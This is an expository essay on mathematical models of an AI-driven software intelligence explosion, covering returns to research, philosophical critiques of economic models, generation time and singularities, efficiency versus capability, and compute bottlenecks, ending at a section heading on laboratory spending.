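There is good evidence that the mechanism exists. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The link from efficiency to labour is little more than arithmetic, since halving the compute needed to run a system lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But the loop is not yet complete, as GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, though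 newer systems are probably getting close. The evidence so far therefore covers only partial automation, not the full automation that the equation describes.

### Cartwright's objection

The claim that the mechanism works the same way outside the model is harder to defend. Nancy Cartwright does not object to unrealistic assumptions as such. *The vanity of rigour in economics* (Cartwright, 2007) compares attacking economists for making them to attacking Galileo for rolling balls down a very smooth plane. Smoothing the plane reveals what Cartwright calls a capacity of gravity, a tendency that a cause carries from one setting to another.

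Cartwright (2009), in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, argues that other unrealistic assumptions make up for a shortage of well-tested principles. Physicists have many such principles from which to derive results, but economists have few, so they add structural assumptions about how the imaginary economy works. Without these assumptions they could derive nothing interesting, so their results depend on them. Extending such a result to a real economy, where the assumptions are false, "seems a bad bet".

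Cartwright (2002), *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, works through a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides. The model is meant to show that unemployment persists because people lose skills while out of work, which discourages employers from creating jobs. It has two generations of workers, each in the job market for exactly two periods. Everyone is out of work at least briefly at the end of each period, and a fixed bargaining rule sets wages. Pissarides gets his result because these details make the number of jobs on offer depend on this period's chance of finding work multiplied by last period's. Losing skills may well prolong real unemployment, but the model doesn't isolate that effect in the way a smooth plane isolates gravity. Removing every outside disturbance from a real labour market would not leave two generations of workers and two periods.

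The software model makes both kinds of assumption. Fixed hardware is like the smooth plane, since a real company could stop buying chips and the loop would keep running. The power law and its constant exponents are structural assumptions. No principle of computer science implies that λ stays the same when the workforce grows from thousands of people to millions of AI systems.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. If automation increases the workforce a thousandfold, then with λ at 1.40, progress becomes about 16,000 times as fast and software quality doubles every twelve minutes.

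In Chan and colleagues' timetable, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is today's rate, while Forethought's rough guess is that automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two. Both set Jones's equation aside at the moment of automation, when it gives an absurd answer, and return to it for every doubling afterwards. This may be sensible, but it needs a reason, because the workforce grows another thousandfold over the next ten doublings. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. They add that even "infinitely many Alec Radfords" (Radford is a leading AI researcher) could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time.

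### Sugden's credible worlds

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden gives a different account of how we learn from models like these. He argues that each describes an invented world, not a simplified copy of the real one, and that we generalise from it to the real world by induction. The more easily we can believe that the invented world might have existed, the more confident we are in generalising from it.

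One of his cases is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Akerlof assumes that quality is evenly distributed and that any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price P, owners sell only cars worth less than P to them, so the average car on sale is worth P/2 to its owner and three-quarters of P to a buyer. No one will buy at any price, so the market collapses. This result depends on a number that Akerlof made up. If cars were worth two and a half times as much to buyers, the average one would be worth 1.25 times the price to them, and people would trade.

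Real people buy used cars, so the model's conclusion is literally false. Sugden still thinks Akerlof discovered that bad cars tend to drive out good ones when sellers know more than buyers. That tendency does not depend on the made-up number, though the market's collapse does.

In the software model, AI that does research speeds up progress under almost any assumptions. Whether the speedup is large enough to overcome diminishing returns depends on the exponents, just as whether Akerlof's market collapses depends on how much more buyers value the cars than sellers do. Sugden's account supports generalising about the speedup, but gives much less support to the claim that r is above 1, and almost none to any predicted date.

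Credibility also has limits as a test. In a passage that *Introduction on Modeling* quotes, Sugden requires a model's assumptions to fit with one another and with what people know about real causes. Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, stresses that the step from model to world relies on "some significant similarity" between them. The feedback loop passes easily, since engineers already use better chips to design better chips, but a world in which software doubles every twelve minutes does not. The same equation also produces a world in which software doubles every 4.5 months, then every 3.4, then every 2.6, which seems believable mostly because those numbers resemble recent experience.

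Sugden's cases also have an advantage over takeoff models, because the patterns they explain can already be observed. He separates three claims that Akerlof makes: that a pattern occurs, that a possible cause of it is present, and that the cause produces the pattern. Akerlof could point to the pattern, since almost-new cars do sell for much less than new ones, and he needed the model only to connect it to a cause. Takeoff modellers can point to a possible cause, but the pattern they infer from it, self-sustaining acceleration after full automation, lies in the future, so they cannot yet check it as an economist can check a prediction about used-car prices.

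Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, continued to contrast his account with Cartwright's, but robustness analysis is a practical response to her objection that does not require choosing between them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists do this when they refine a model, much as Levins did in biology. For the software loop, the obvious assumptions to change are the power law and the constant exponents.

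### What could cancel the loop

An omitted factor could defeat the argument without stopping AI research, since it would only have to lower r by 28%, from 1.39 to 1. Computing power may do so. Ho and Whitfill find that one standard way of including it divides r by three, which takes all their estimates below 1, though Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get divergent answers from two versions of their model. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs.

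Other omissions could make the loop stronger than the model implies. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, making AI systems smarter would add more to research than the assumption E = kA allows. Nobody has measured the omitted factors on either side well enough to estimate their net effect.

Some omitted factors would also delay acceleration without preventing it. Forethought argues that training time is one of them. If researchers make training thirty times as efficient, they can use part of the gain to finish a run in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective compute. Progress can keep accelerating as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last. But if developers need every efficiency gain to improve the next system, training runs will stay as long as they are now,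 and if each run takes three months, the feedback loop can repeat at most four times a year.

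## How the choice of curve and of continuous time changes the result

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every gain in software speeds up research immediately. In a laboratory whose training runs last three months, gains take longer to have an effect. Ord examines how the equation's predictions change when each round of the loop takes time, and when the speed of progress is not proportional to a power of A. Either change can remove the singularity that the equation produces whenever p is above 1.

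### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth is faster than exponential if the proportional growth rate eventually passes every fixed level. Under a power law this happens only when p is above 1, and A then always becomes infinite at a finite date, so it is easy to assume that the two properties go together. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The proportional growth rate is now log A, which has no upper limit but climbs very slowly. In the table, A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months.

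| dA/dt proportional to | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings | A thousand doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A² | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |
| A log A | 12, 7.0, 5.0, 3.9, 3.2 | 3.5 years | 10 years |

In the top row each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 24 months. The AI 2027 forecast used a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so that curve also has a singularity. In the bottom row the doublings shorten by a smaller and smaller percentage, and their total length eventually passes any given number of months. The first million take twenty years. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

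Ord gives a test that works for any curve. Write the equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times over every level from the starting point A₀ upwards gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*, but if it grows without limit, there is no singularity. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, or A levels off. The test depends on the whole curve, because fast growth at high levels can make up for slow growth at low ones.

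The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same border long before. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he solved dx/dt = x(1 + log x) and got a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". Squaring the factor 1 + log x brought the singularity back.

Real progress could follow A log A if, for example, A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Ord admits that this requires narrow conditions, and that progress could easily depart from the curve if ideas get harder to find. He also reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A to powers above 1 because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. This is a weak reason for choosing a curve, because if every such equation stops applying at some point, an infinity beyond that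 point is no evidence against the equation.

### Counting in rounds

The move from continuous time to separate rounds matters more. Take f(A) = A² with A starting at 1. In continuous time the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. If the loop instead runs in rounds of length 1, each round adds A² to the current A, and the sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, ...

At time 1, when the continuous model reaches infinity, this round-by-round model has reached 2. It stays finite at every date, whatever f is, because only finitely many rounds happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

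The two models differ in how often gains compound. In continuous time, a tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, while in rounds it has no effect until the next round. Using rounds removes the singularity, but growth is still extremely fast. Suppose there are ten rounds in each unit of time and each adds a tenth of A². Then A is 6.1 at time 1, about 16,000 at time 1.5, and above 10^100 at time 2.

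Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is impossible under the power law, but Ord concludes that it is "the default" once a model takes rounds into account.

### Generation time

Rounds need not all take the same time. Ord calls the time taken to go once round the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions. He proves that a model built from rounds has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

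1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. A grows without bound as the rounds continue.

If the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Adding 1 to A in each round is then enough for a singularity. If every round takes at least a week, even enormous gains per round will not produce one.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each round in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes a year. The first round doubles A and the fourth multiplies it by 43, so the doubling time falls from a year to about two months. As the sequence continues, the doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at a year. Growth with falling doubling times is faster than exponential, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity.

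Two months after Ord's paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined the question with two models based on Chan and colleagues' equation. In the first, separate improvements arrive at random moments, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as A grows, following a power law. This model has a singularity with probability 1 whenever the returns to software research r are above 1, as in continuous time. In the second, an improvement adds to research labour only after a fixed delay, and there is no singularity for any value of r, however short the delay.

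These results agree with Ord's theorem and clarify its practical meaning. A minimum wait between steps prevents a singularity, but breaking progress into steps is not enough by itself.

### Solomonoff's shrinking halvings

In the oldest worked model of this kind, machines shorten their own generation time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Once machines with the capacity of that whole community join it, the next halving takes two years.

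Ord presents the idea in its simplest form. If each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed at which the digital researchers work, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Solomonoff's own equations are more careful, since his machines cost money:

dc/dt = Rx

(1/x) dx/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. R is the yearly budget, scaled so that an R of 1 buys machines equal to the whole human community each year at the starting price. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. A budget one hundredth the size makes the wait less than five times as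 long, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) shows that a singularity does not require computing power to grow exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. Moravec started with that assumption, decided it was "surely too optimistic", and tried weaker ones. Growth was exponential when computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, but he unexpectedly found a singularity when it rose with the square of knowledge.

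The same boundary appears if we count generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to design its successor. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, successive designs take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, they take about 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75 months and so on, and the total stays below 20 months however many generations there are.

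Solomonoff and Moravec used continuous equations, but Ord points out that their idea works just as well in rounds, because faster machines directly shorten the generation time. The software loop is different when better software only lets a company run more AI researchers in parallel, which can make each round more productive but not shorter. Shorter rounds and more productive rounds both raise the same quantity in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, so the equation does not distinguish a loop that could have a singularity from one that could not.

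Forethought describes training runs that get shorter and shorter. If they kept shrinking fast enough forever, they would produce a singularity, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

### What the date of a singularity means

Solomonoff did not believe the infinities his equations produced. He wrote that an infinity in science usually indicates that the equations are breaking down. He still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the date his equations gave.

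In a famous example from population studies, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve in 1960 to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. It fitted the historical record well, but population growth began to slow within a decade of its publication.

The date t* is therefore the latest moment up to which an equation could remain true, and the equation gives no information about how much earlier it will fail. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, report a simulation with full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere that "generates a singularity within six years". On this reading, the simulation must stop matching the world within six years. How far AI gets before then depends on limits that have to come from outside the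 equation. (Infinity can also be harmless, since the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite when it stops making them.)

Even a single model can give a wide range of dates for the singularity. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' estimates and model progress as a series of random improvements. If each improvement doubles software quality, the singularity takes 19 months on average, with a 90% range from under 10 months to almost 32. If each improvement is 1%, the range narrows to between 15.5 and 18 months. Uncertainty about r matters more. Using one published interval for r, 0.73 to 2.09, they find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. They offer these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

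### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Others take months, such as designing a better way to train a model. A system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly because those tools are only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher.

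An explosion passes through distinct phases if generation time has a floor and each round improves A by a constant percentage. Suppose each round improves A by 10% and the first round takes three months.

- **Human speed.** Four rounds a year raise A by 46% a year, and growth is exponential.
- **Speeding up.** AI takes over more of the work, and each round is 10% shorter than the last. Growth is now faster than exponential. After 24 rounds, or about 28 months, a round takes a week and A has risen tenfold.
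- **Machine speed.** Rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but with 52 rounds a year A rises about 140-fold each year.
- **Levelling off.** A approaches a ceiling.

An observer who fitted a curve during the second phase would get an excellent fit, with generation times that add up to 30 months, and could predict a singularity for that date. The singularity would never come, but two months after the curve stopped fitting, AI would be improving faster than at any earlier time.

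An intelligence explosion could also hit a ceiling well before the limits of intelligence itself, where discussions of takeoff often assume it would end. Ord lists several lower limits that could stop it, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information missing from the available training data.

### The range that matters

A defender of the power law can reply that Ord has removed an infinity nobody expected A to reach, and that the equation only has to fit until AI is far beyond human ability. Ord grants much of this, since a curve that fits only briefly can still cover an enormous rise in capability.

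Whether the reply works depends on how long a round takes compared with a doubling. When doublings take much longer than rounds, discrete rounds and continuous time give nearly the same answer. In Chan and colleagues' model, successive doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If a round takes a week, the continuous equation stays reasonable for about eleven doublings, a two-thousandfold gain, before the doublings become as short as the rounds. If a round takes three months, the third doubling is already shorter than a round.

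Li and colleagues' delayed equation makes it possible to put a size on the error. The table uses Chan and colleagues' exponents and assumes that, before AI takes over all the research, software quality has been doubling every 4.5 months. (The figures without a delay are slightly lower than in the earlier table because here 4.5 months is the pace at the start, and the pace rises during the first doubling.)

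| | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | about 16 months | about 17 months |
| Three-month delay | about 24 months | about 32 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months throughout | 45 months | 90 months |

With the delay, a thousandfold gain takes 50% longer and a millionfold gain takes nearly twice as long, though both still arrive much sooner than they would at a steady pace. The power law therefore correctly predicts a large acceleration but is badly wrong about the timing of the later doublings. The delayed equation is also a simplification, and Li and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately.

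The defender's reply also exposes a weakness in Ord's method. He sorts growth by what happens as A or time goes to infinity, and he calls this "a big problem" for applying his results, since real growth will meet some limit first. One of his comparisons shows how large the problem can be. In one imaginary loop, each round multiplies A by 2^A and the nth round takes 1/n years. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. By Ord's theorem, the second loop has a singularity, after roughly a century, and the first does not. But if both start at 1, after about two years the first has passed 10^600 while the second has reached about 3.

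Ord hopes that categories which are natural in the ideal case will also be natural in practice, and compares them to the theory of computation, which is useful even though it assumes unlimited memory. This hope is reasonable for the role of generation time, which affects growth over any range. It is much less reasonable for the distinction between growth with and without a singularity, because any finite stretch of progress could look the same in both cases.

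### What measurements can settle

That line matters to anyone trying to forecast an explosion. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under a power law, this rising growth rate implies that p is above 1 and a singularity is on the way. If the growth rate instead keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A is finite at every date.

Ord uses "explosion" to mean growth towards a singularity. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about functional form, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For explosions in this sense, the conclusion follows directly from his test, because the test depends on the whole curve. Measurements are more useful for the narrower question of whether progress will be much faster a year from now. Ord would still count a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence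 for an explosion, alongside evidence on whether the exponent is changing and how far generation time can fall.

Knowing the functional form would still not guarantee an early warning. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and has to decide only whether improvements are arriving at a steady pace or at one particular accelerating pace. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs nine improvements to keep the chance of error below 5%. These take about 17 months on average, leaving less than two months before the singularity. If each improvement raises quality by 1%, the observer needs 130, but these take under seven months, leaving about ten months before the singularity. Real observers see model releases and benchmark scores, not individual improvements, so they would probably do worse.

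Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially the time taken by the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. A company can calculate these times from start and end dates, whereas the exponent p has to be estimated from rough measures of software quality and research labour.

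## What a single number for AI capability leaves out

The "software quality" in most takeoff models measures training efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. Matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about a 700th as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. By this definition, software became about 700 times better, but a model that only matches GPT-2 still cannot debug a training run, however little computing power it took to train.

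### Efficiency and capability

An efficiency gain lets AI do the same work with less computing power, while a capability gain lets it do work it couldn't do before. Most takeoff models track efficiency. Ord explains that this avoids having to measure intelligence, and that efficiency converts directly into labour. He adds that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and leaves the intelligence explosion itself unmodelled. A millionfold gain in software quality could equally mean the same AI running on a millionth of the computing power, though people usually take such a result to mean a vastly smarter machine.

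Cunningham and colleagues keep the two apart, with A for efficiency and C for capability. If successive gains in efficiency add less and less capability, efficiency can accelerate while capability does not. They give an extreme case in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until developers buy more computing power. Real software is not this extreme, but there is strong evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones.

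A single number also hides differences between kinds of capability. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to find better algorithms, which is all the feedback loop needs, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve faster and faster at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving at an ordinary pace in messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The acceleration might not stay narrow, since a system good only at improving algorithms could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything.

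### Freshmen and Alec Radford

The idea-production equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher such as Alec Radford. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can match a much better one.

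Tadepalli replaces the single stock with a range of research tasks, an approach economists use to study automation. Humans can do every task, and AI can do a share α of them, which is the model's measure of capability. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by a fixed stock of chips gives X, the supply of AI labour in units of one human researcher, and L is the number of humans. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how easily one task can substitute for another, with 0 meaning that no substitution is possible.

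Research output R then has two upper limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The upper line is the total supply of labour. The lower line is what the humans could achieve on their remaining tasks if AI labour were free and unlimited. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the humans would produce alone, calculated with Tadepalli's full formula and central value of σ, 0.61.

| AI labour per human | Half of tasks automated | Nine-tenths of tasks automated |
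|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 315 |

If half of the tasks are automated, going from a hundred AI workers per human to ten thousand hardly helps, because the work still has to wait for humans to do the other half. Automating more tasks doesn't help at all when there is only one AI worker per human, because it just spreads the same chips over more tasks.

Better AI technology feeds back into research through both channels, by making AI labour cheaper and by enlarging the share of tasks it can do. In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower channel allows. Tadepalli therefore gets two ratios in place of the single r:

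r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

r_C = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

The ratio r_E is the usual measure of returns to software research, applied to the cost of running AI instead of the cost of training it. A software intelligence explosion requires both ratios to be above 1.

### Measuring the two channels

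Testing the efficiency channel requires an estimate of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score is falling. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the prices of running openly available models, and gets a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year. Research staff at leading companies grew at about 0.86 a year, so r_E is 1.07, just above the threshold.

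The capability channel is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. If the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k), each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 for k, that fraction is 60%. If humans still had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them 4% and the next 1.6%.

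Time horizons have grown at about 1.93 a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. Together, these numbers give an r_C of about 3.5. This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Keeping k at 1.31 but setting σ to 0 also gives about 1.4, and making both changes gives about 0.5. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since choosing the next experiment may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a day of routine coding.

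Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. The efficiency ratio was above 1 in 56% of draws and the capability ratio in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%, so looking at either alone makes an explosion seem more likely than the model implies. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, and it held in 80% of draws. Better data on efficiency would help most, because the four estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. That spread alone could put r_E anywhere between 0.1 and 1.4.

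The objection about Radford still partly applies to the model. Within a task, Tadepalli counts better quality as higher efficiency, so an AI that does the task superbly is equivalent to one that does it adequately but more efficiently. A hundred mediocre choices of research direction can therefore still replace one brilliant choice. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research. It also omits the computing power that experiments use.

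### Changing the scale

People who agree on which AI systems are better can still disagree about how to measure their capability numerically. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' strength is usually measured in Elo points and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third each year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct because Elo measures the odds on a logarithmic scale.

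Measuring capability by log A instead of A can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does for the curve dA/dt = A log A. The change doesn't remove a singularity, because if A goes to infinity at some date, log A does too. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, so a singularity in one is also a singularity in the other.

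The exponent p is less robust. Suppose p is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues estimate. If we measure progress by A² instead of A, p becomes about 1.2, and if we use the square root of A, it becomes 1.78. In both cases p stays above 1 and the date of the singularity doesn't move, but the value 1.39 is meaningful only for a particular scale. This is a good reason to model efficiency, which has a natural scale in computing power, rather than capability, which has no natural scale.

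Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating capability as an intermediate variable, so that its scale cancels out. They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. If Epoch rescaled its index so that every point became two, both percentages would roughly halve and the comparison would not change. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

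### Harmless infinities and time horizons

Some measures of capability go to infinity even when nothing remarkable has happened. Suppose an AI system makes 0.1 mistakes an hour on average, or one every ten hours, and that this rate falls by 0.01 every month. The mean time between failures is 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months the system makes no mistakes, so the mean time between failures is infinite. This measure follows dA/dt = kA² exactly and reaches its singularity at ten months. Over the same period, the chance of getting through an hour without a mistake rises from 90% to 95% after five months, 99% after nine and 100% after ten.

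Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates would remove it. The singularity at the centre remains whatever coordinates are used.

| Statement about progress | On a logarithmic scale | On a scale that stops at 100% |
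|---|---|---|
| One system is better than another | Still true | Still true |
| AI first did a certain task in March | Still true | Still true |
| Growth is exponential | Growth is linear | Growth levels off |
| Growth is faster than exponential | May be exponential or slower | May be steady or slowing |
| The measure is infinite at date t* | Still true, with the same date | The measure reaches 100% at t* |

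METR's time horizon behaves much like a mean time between failures. If mistakes come at a constant rate, the horizon at a 50% success rate is about 0.7 times the mean time between failures, so in the example it would rise from 7 hours to 14, 69 and then infinity. At the singularity, the system would have become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, so a forecaster who fitted a curve to the early months could predict the date correctly but be wrong to expect unlimited intelligence. Ord notes that the system might still be poor at learning from few examples, learning on the job or creative work, and that another system could solve much harder problems with less computing power. The horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can finish rather than the speed at which it works, so an infinite horizon would also be no reason to expect a shorter generation time.

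The claim that "the horizon doubles every four months" therefore partly reflects the scale used. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling raises the most that the human researchers could achieve with unlimited AI labour about tenfold, even though the automated share of research rises by less each time, from 90% to 96% and then 98.4%. Research output is the relevant scale for takeoff, so a forecast based on time horizons needs an explanation of how they translate into research output.

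### When one number is enough

One defence of the single number is that it is easier to work with. A modeller can estimate r from two growth rates, but Tadepalli's r_C also requires k, σ and the share of progress due to software. No direct estimate of σ exists. A modeller can also define the number narrowly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines its variable for a fixed mix of tasks at a fixed level of performance, and describes it as "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

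Ord defends efficiency models differently, arguing that they give something like a lower bound on the speed of progress. At every stage AI could also work on making itself smarter, so the best mix of that and efficiency work should bring progress at least as fast as efficiency gains alone.

This works only if cheaper AI labour produces more research. While humans still have to do half the tasks, ten thousand AI workers per human raise output about sixfold, whereas a model with a single stock of labour would predict a ten-thousandfold increase. The error may be small if the question is only whether an explosion happens. Efficiency was growing fast enough while capability was not in only 7% of Tadepalli's draws.

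Ord's defence is much stronger once AI can do every research task. Human work then no longer limits output, which in Tadepalli's formula becomes L + X, a single stock again. The objection about Radford also no longer applies if each copy can already do what Radford does. The models of Chan and colleagues and Forethought meet this condition, though shortages of computing power for experiments could still slow progress below the supposed lower bound.

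Even then, the bound applies to the amount of research labour, not to what AI can do. A conclusion about AI capability also requires assuming that a huge number of researchers at today's best human level would find ways to build something better than themselves. Human researchers have already built systems that surpass them at chess and many other well-defined tasks, which is some reason to believe this, but an efficiency model doesn't cover how long it would take to surpass them at the remaining tasks.

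## Adding computing power, bottlenecks and the wider economy

The equation for the software loop leaves out the computing power that experiments need, as well as data, chip factories and investors. Adding one of these factors can change when an explosion happens, how large it is, or whether it happens.

If AI researchers waste half their effort, however many of them there are, and λ is 1, then k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p halves. Every date in the forecast becomes twice as far away, but each doubling still takes less time than the one before. If the waste instead grows with the workforce, so that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while β stays at 0.505, the returns to software research (r) drop from 1.39 to 0.99. Progress then slows down instead of speeding up. A ceiling on software quality can leave the early acceleration unchanged and limit only how far it goes.

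### Substitutes and complements

Labour and computing power may be complements, like the research tasks in Tadepalli's model. A laboratory with a thousand good ideas and only enough chips to test ten of them gains little from more ideas. But labour and computing power may instead be substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. AI researchers might design experiments so carefully that they need fewer, or learn from small experiments what used to require large ones.

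Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the σ in Tadepalli's formula. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu put σ into the idea-production equation. In place of research labour alone, they use research effort F, which combines labour L with the computing power K available for research:

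F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, with γ = 1/2 and both inputs starting at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
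| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

In the top row, a million times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The condition for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the model without computing power.
- If σ is 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ). With γ at two-thirds the threshold is 3, which has the same effect as Ho and Whitfill's division of r by three.
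- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because software progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. A low σ can therefore rule out an explosion at any of the published values of r.

This result is about the long run, though. With σ at 0.5, effort can never more than double, but with σ at 0.9 it can rise 512-fold before computing power stops it. Both values rule out an explosion that continues forever, but the second allows an enormous acceleration first.

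### What the laboratories' spending shows

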